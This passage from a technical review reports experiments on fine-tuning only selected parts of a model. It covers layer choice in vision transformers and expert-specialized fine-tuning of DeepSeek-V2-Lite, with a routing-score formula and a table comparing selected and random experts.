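Lee and colleagues found similar differences in more realistic data. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on medical images from different hospitals, where lighting varied, and on satellite images from different regions. On the medical images, accuracy was 95.6% when they trained only the embedding layer at the input, 92.3% for the whole model, and 87.5% for only the last three layers. The order reversed on the satellite images, with 36.0% for the embedding layer, 38.9% for the whole model, and 44.9% for the last three layers.

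They also tested choosing the layers automatically from their gradients. Training the layers with the largest gradients relative to their weights beat full training, but did no better than choosing the best layers by hand. Gradients can evidently guide the choice, though these experiments used image models and selected whole layers.

The success of training a single block doesn't mean that full training would have changed mostly that block. Lee and colleagues argue that full training did worse because it also changed layers that were already suitable, and the small dataset made it easy to overfit. On the corrupted images, the gap between full training and single-block training narrowed as they added training data. This supports the view that full training changes more than necessary.

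### Training the experts that the data uses most

The most literal test of choosing components by their activation comes from mixture-of-experts models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, introduced expert-specialized fine-tuning, which trains only the experts that the task's tokens use most. They tested it on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where each layer sends every token to two shared experts and to six of its 64 routed experts.

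The method first runs about 131,000 tokens of training data through the base model. It then scores each routed expert in one of two ways. The gate score is the average weight that the router gives the expert. The token score is the expert's share of all routing choices:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbb{1}(g_{i,t}>0)}{6}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $g_{i,t}$ is the weight that the router gives expert $i$ for token $t$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if that weight is positive and 0 otherwise. An expert that receives 30% of the tokens scores 5%, compared with about 1.6% for each expert if all were used equally. In each layer, the method selects the highest-scoring experts until their scores add up to a threshold, which is 20% for token scores and 10% for gate scores. It trains only the selected experts, though the router can still send tokens to any expert.

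The selected experts were specific to the task. The six most used experts in a layer were nearly the same in two samples from one task, while different tasks shared almost none. Most tasks needed 5% to 15% of the experts. *ExpertWeave* (2025), which describes a system for running many models customized this way, gives the same range.

To test whether the choice of experts mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced the selected experts in each layer with the same number of randomly chosen ones. The table gives scores for the gate version. The scores for random experts are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

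| Task | Base model | Full training | Selected experts | Random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.6 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 21.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.9 | 66.4 | 64.9 | 61.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 42.1 | 42.1 | 43.3 | 39.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 44.6 | 42.2 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Intent recognition | 16.8 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | 58.6 | 69.4 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
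| Legal judgments | 17.1 | 47.0 | 49.1 | 46.2 |
| Cherokee to English | 14.5 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 14.8 |
| Average | 33.6 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 45.8 |

Selecting experts by use clearly helped, and nearly matched full training. But training random experts achieved 73% of the average gain over the base model, and 82% in the token version. Most tasks could therefore be learned by training many different sets of experts. The baseline was also stronger than in the Mistral-7B experiments, because Wang and colleagues searched for a suitable learning rate for each training method.

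Cherokee translation accounts for more than half of the total difference between selected and random experts. In the gate version, random experts learned almost nothing from this task, probably because Cherokee text goes to only a few experts. A random set would mostly miss those experts and receive little gradient. The paper reports that translation used fewer experts than most tasks, but not how many Cherokee tokens reached the random experts or whether the experiment used more than one random set. In the token version, the random experts reached 22.7 on this task, so the result may vary considerably with the set.

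Another experiment trained only the shared experts, which are highly active on all text and so aren't specific to any task. This gave an average score of 47.4 with 450 million trainable parameters, compared with 49.4 for training experts selected by token score, which had 1.4 billion. The gap was larger on Cherokee, where the shared experts scored 26.0 and the selected experts scored 36.2. High activity was therefore enough for much of the learning, and task-specific activity mattered most on unfamiliar text.

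The method also protected other abilities. After training on the four specialized tasks without any general data, the model's average score on mathematics and code fell from 40.5 to 31.5 with full training, but only to 39.7 or 39.8 with selected experts. The paper doesn't give the same figures for random experts, so the benefit may come from freezing most of the model, regardless of which experts were trained.

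Wang and colleagues motivate their method by arguing that full training also updates experts that are poorly suited to the task. If so, full training changes more than the parts that the data activates most, but they did not measure how much each expert's weights changed. A researcher could do this with the fully trained models from these experiments, and compare each expert's weight change with the share of the task's tokens that the base model routes to it.
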